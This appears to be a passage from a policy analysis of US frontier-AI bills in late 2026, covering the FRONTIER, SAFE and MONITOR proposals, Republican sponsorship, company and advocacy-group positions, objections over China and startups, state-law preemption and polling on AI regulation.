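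Democrats won the November election and will retake Congress in January 2027, according to Hashim and colleagues. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of Senate Commerce, and he would lose control over which AI bills the committee considers. Stiffler (2026) reports in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* that Cantwell's October framework calls for mandatory standards and developer accountability.

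The new majority will still need Republican votes. If it held 51 Senate seats and voted together, it would need nine Republicans to reach 60 votes and 16 to override a veto. MONITOR has no Republican backers now, so it would fall short even if every Democrat supported it.

The record of Republican sponsorship shows where those votes might come from:

- Hawley supports compulsory participation in government tests.
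- Obernolte, Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, with its audits and emergency orders.
- Moran supports a power to shut models down.
- Maloy supports SAFE's government tests and binding standards.
- Pat Harrigan of North Carolina supports monitoring of AI systems that do AI research.

Harrigan's bill is the mildest of these. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. Whitesides' office, CAISI could ask companies in its testing program how much of their development work AI does without human review. Its pre-release evaluations would also have to test whether a model can do AI research by itself.

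None of these Republicans has sponsored a bill that makes a developer wait for a license. Maloy comes closest with SAFE. In an essay for Transformer, where Hashim and colleagues work, Moran argued that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with protections that still let the country move fast. Trahan argued in the same series that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver those protections.

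### What the companies want

OpenAI's public position has moved the furthest. Its June blueprint relied on voluntary testing and on federal rules that would replace state ones. OpenAI also warned in it that AI systems that help build their successors would put more competitive pressure on companies and countries than existing institutions could handle, according to a markup by the Institute for Security and Technology. In September the company endorsed FRONTIER's requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In early December its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people "in control of the future".

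This is still well short of the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023. OpenAI already expected outside audits under the September accord, so FRONTIER would require little of it beyond what it had agreed to, and a law would also bind its competitors.

Anthropic supported California's SB 53 in 2025. It also supports a stop power in principle, but the backlash against its October draft suggests that its support for a particular bill would depend on how hard the bill made the power to use.

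Google and Meta have put more effort into opposing separate state rules than into any federal testing plan. Google asked the White House in March 2025 to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier AI. Meta set up political committees that year to back state candidates friendly to the industry. Both companies accepted outside audits, at least as a voluntary measure, when they signed the September accord, but it does not commit them to support a law.

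AI companies and investors are spending heavily on the same dispute. Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns for a single national framework, began in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Hashim and colleagues expect AI interests to spend far more on the 2028 election than they did on the 2026 midterms.

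Some smaller developers fear costs that a large company could easily afford, while others mainly want to be included in the discussions. Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and FRONTIER sponsor, started the Innovators Caucus in September to give small AI businesses more say in a federal framework.

### What the advocacy groups want

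Twenty organizations signed the September 16 letter to Senate leaders that Americans for Responsible Innovation published. They included AI safety groups, Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote his state's frontier AI law, signed as an individual. The signatories asked for binding standards, independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed.

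The signatories called these demands the minimum they would expect, and the letter did not ask for licensing. SAFE meets most of the demands. FRONTIER's July text fails two of the three because it has no binding safety standards and would displace some state law. Public Knowledge signed the letter but still supports FRONTIER.

The consumer group Public Citizen, in *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections*, also urged a congressional committee to reject provisions that would make federal benefits depend on states weakening their laws. Such a provision would not strictly be preemption, but a state that needed the money might still repeal its law.

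Labor groups joined the opposition to the June draft, which covered AI's effects on workers as well as model safety. Its preemption clause applied only to laws that specifically regulated the development of a model, not to laws on how people use AI. Under that reading, a state could still have barred employers from letting software decide whom to fire. But critics feared a broader reading, and a company could argue that a rule on how a hiring model must behave also regulates how developers build it. A drafter who wants union support could list employment laws among the exceptions.

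There are civil liberties arguments both for and against the proposals. Digital rights groups such as Public Knowledge want outsiders to be able to check powerful companies, while libertarians object to letting officials decide which software people may publish. Trahan's point about keeping oversight out of the security agencies may appeal to both groups. It is also an argument against the Warner bill, which would send model weights to the NSA.

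### The main objections

Johnson's version of the objection about China is aimed at a moratorium, which none of the three current bills would impose. It has some force against SAFE, which could limit the pace of development and would require tests before internal use. Suppose a company trains a new model every six months and each test delays internal use by three weeks. Over two years, the company would go without its newest model for a total of 12 weeks. Its research would fall behind by less than that, because engineers could keep working with the previous model.

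MONITOR would delay sales, but it should slow research much less because engineers could use the new model throughout the review. FRONTIER would normally delay neither sales nor research. Schiff agreed in September that the country cannot "cede ground to China", and supporters of his bill can answer the objection by keeping the reviews short. The objection is harder to answer for SAFE's limits on development, because a limit that worked would deliberately slow American companies. This is why the employees who signed the July statement wanted an international effort.

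One objection is that audit costs would entrench incumbents. An audit that costs $10 million a year would take 20% of revenue at a company that earns $50 million, but 0.1% at one that earns $10 billion. FRONTIER's sponsors reply that the bill ties coverage to large investments in AI, so smaller companies avoid what Rep. Obernolte's office called "one-size-fits-all mandates" in its announcement. That is a good answer for audits, since only the largest companies would need an IVO.

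A startup that has spent most of its money on one model may not survive a long wait for approval, while a large company can rely on income from its existing products. Schiff warned in September against regulation that would "lock in monopolies" or give broad exemptions that shut out competitors. His bill could reduce the risk to startups by giving small applicants firm deadlines and free help with testing, but a small company with a dangerous model would still have to wait.

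Trump made nearly the opposite argument. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them if the government enforced it strongly. The same rule cannot both ruin the leading companies and protect them from competition, but they could benefit from light rules and still be hurt by strict ones. OpenAI's support for FRONTIER is therefore not evidence that it would support MONITOR.

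An American approval rule might keep an American company from publishing an open-weight model while a foreign developer published a similar one. Users would download the foreign model, and the United States would lose some influence without anyone being safer. This problem is serious if the two models are equally capable, but much less so if the American model would be the first of its kind, because a delay would give hospitals and software companies time to prepare. Officials could consider foreign models when deciding how long to hold a release, but exempting every model that only matched the last one would steadily lower the standard.

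Opponents of licensing call it a prior restraint on speech. Supporters can reply that a license to release a hacking tool regulates what the software does to other people's computers, regardless of the ideas its code expresses. Requiring reports instead of licenses would still carry constitutional risk, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against parts of a California law that required platforms to report on how they moderated content. Requirements to disclose test results and incidents are probably safer, because they cover facts about a product rather than a company's opinions on political controversies.

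### State laws as a bargaining chip

The industry's strongest reason to want a federal bill has been that it could replace state laws. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. None requires companies to get approval before releasing a model. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025).

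SB 1047, the much stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a state board to oversee them. The AEI report defends the lighter approach of mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Washington has fought over these laws since before some of them existed.

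| Date | Measure | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Cruz's provision in a budget bill | Moratorium; the Senate removed it |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Pressure on states through lawsuits and federal money |
| March 2026 | Bill by Beyer, Jacobs, Lieu and others | Would forbid federal preemption |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Would displace laws on AI development for three years |
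| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Would displace laws covering three specific functions |
| September 2026 | Senate leaders' talks | Would override state laws |
| November and December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR | Would leave stronger state laws in place |

The Senate removed Cruz's provision by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried to put a moratorium in the defense bill, and Sen. Markey's office urged Democrats to oppose the whole bill if it included one. Congress left the moratorium out, and Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the order relied on other kinds of pressure. Markey responded with a bill to bar the administration from spending federal money to carry out the order, and Schiff was among the senators who joined him, according to Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025).

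In March, five House Democrats introduced a bill that would explicitly prohibit federal preemption of state AI laws, as Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) reported. Beyer and Jacobs, who later wrote SAFE with Maloy, were among the five, so their decision to let states go further than SAFE was no surprise. Trahan's decision to do the same was a bigger change, because she had put her name to the three-year ban in June.

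Trahan's office had described the June draft as "federalizing" the three states' frontier laws. The draft would have moved their transparency, audit and whistleblower protection requirements into federal law, which state attorneys general could still have enforced. But Roll Call noted that the draft made no legal distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. A state would have had to wait three years to add a requirement such as testing before release. Carson objected that this turned a minimum standard into a maximum. The July text narrowed the clause to three functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, and still let states regulate deployment.

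How much the companies would gain from preemption depends on what the states require. California gives a developer 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and New York gives 72 hours. A company can comply with both by reporting within 72 hours everywhere, and a single safety framework can probably satisfy several states with minor additions. The "fifty-state patchwork" that FRONTIER's sponsors warn about is therefore a fairly small burden as long as the rules require only disclosure.

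If states required approval before a model's release, and one large state refused a model that the others allowed, the company would have to keep that state's residents from using it or withhold it nationwide. The most cautious state might in practice decide for the whole country. Congress therefore has a better case for preempting state law if it wants a federal license than if it only wants reports, though the state laws now in force do not create this conflict.

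Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, which implies that she might accept it with a strong one. As a compromise, Congress could displace a state's rule only after a federal rule on the same subject had taken effect. Under SAFE, for example, California's reporting rules would stay in force during the 18-month wait. If the federal agency later lost its funding or stopped enforcing its rules, the state's authority could return automatically.

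The November and December bills leave out preemption of state law, giving up a bargaining chip before negotiations start. Hashim and colleagues see that as a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable, and it should please the groups that wrote to the Senate. But without preemption, a federal bill offers much less to companies, which would have to obey both federal and state rules, and to Republican senators who want one national standard. Sponsors who need nine or more Republican votes may have to put some preemption back.

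### What polls can show

Most Americans want more regulation of AI than they expect to get. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American competitiveness in technology, surveyed about 3,100 adults in the spring of 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

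These samples are large enough that chance cannot explain such wide gaps. The wording is a bigger problem for anyone citing the polls in favor of a license. Respondents who fear that regulation will not go far enough may be thinking of fake videos, lost jobs or privacy. Gallup's question did mention a tradeoff, so it is better evidence of support for safety rules in general, but it combined safety with data security. Someone could give the same answers and support every rule in the July FRONTIER Act, yet still oppose a federal veto over new models.

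Transformer's poll for its series on the 2028 election found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. A slowdown is closer to SAFE's limits on the pace of development than to MONITOR's license, because a regulator could approve every model quickly without slowing development. Voters who want a slowdown also may not accept its specific drawbacks, such as waiting longer for a better medical model.

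A useful poll would describe the choice facing Congress. It could ask one group whether a company should need federal approval before releasing its most powerful models, and another whether the government should only be able to stop models it finds dangerous. Both questions should mention a delay of up to 60 days and the possibility that a dangerous model gets through. If support were about the same for both, a sponsor would have little reason to risk Republican votes by insisting on approval. If people clearly preferred approval, Schiff would have a much stronger argument for reintroducing MONITOR unchanged in January.
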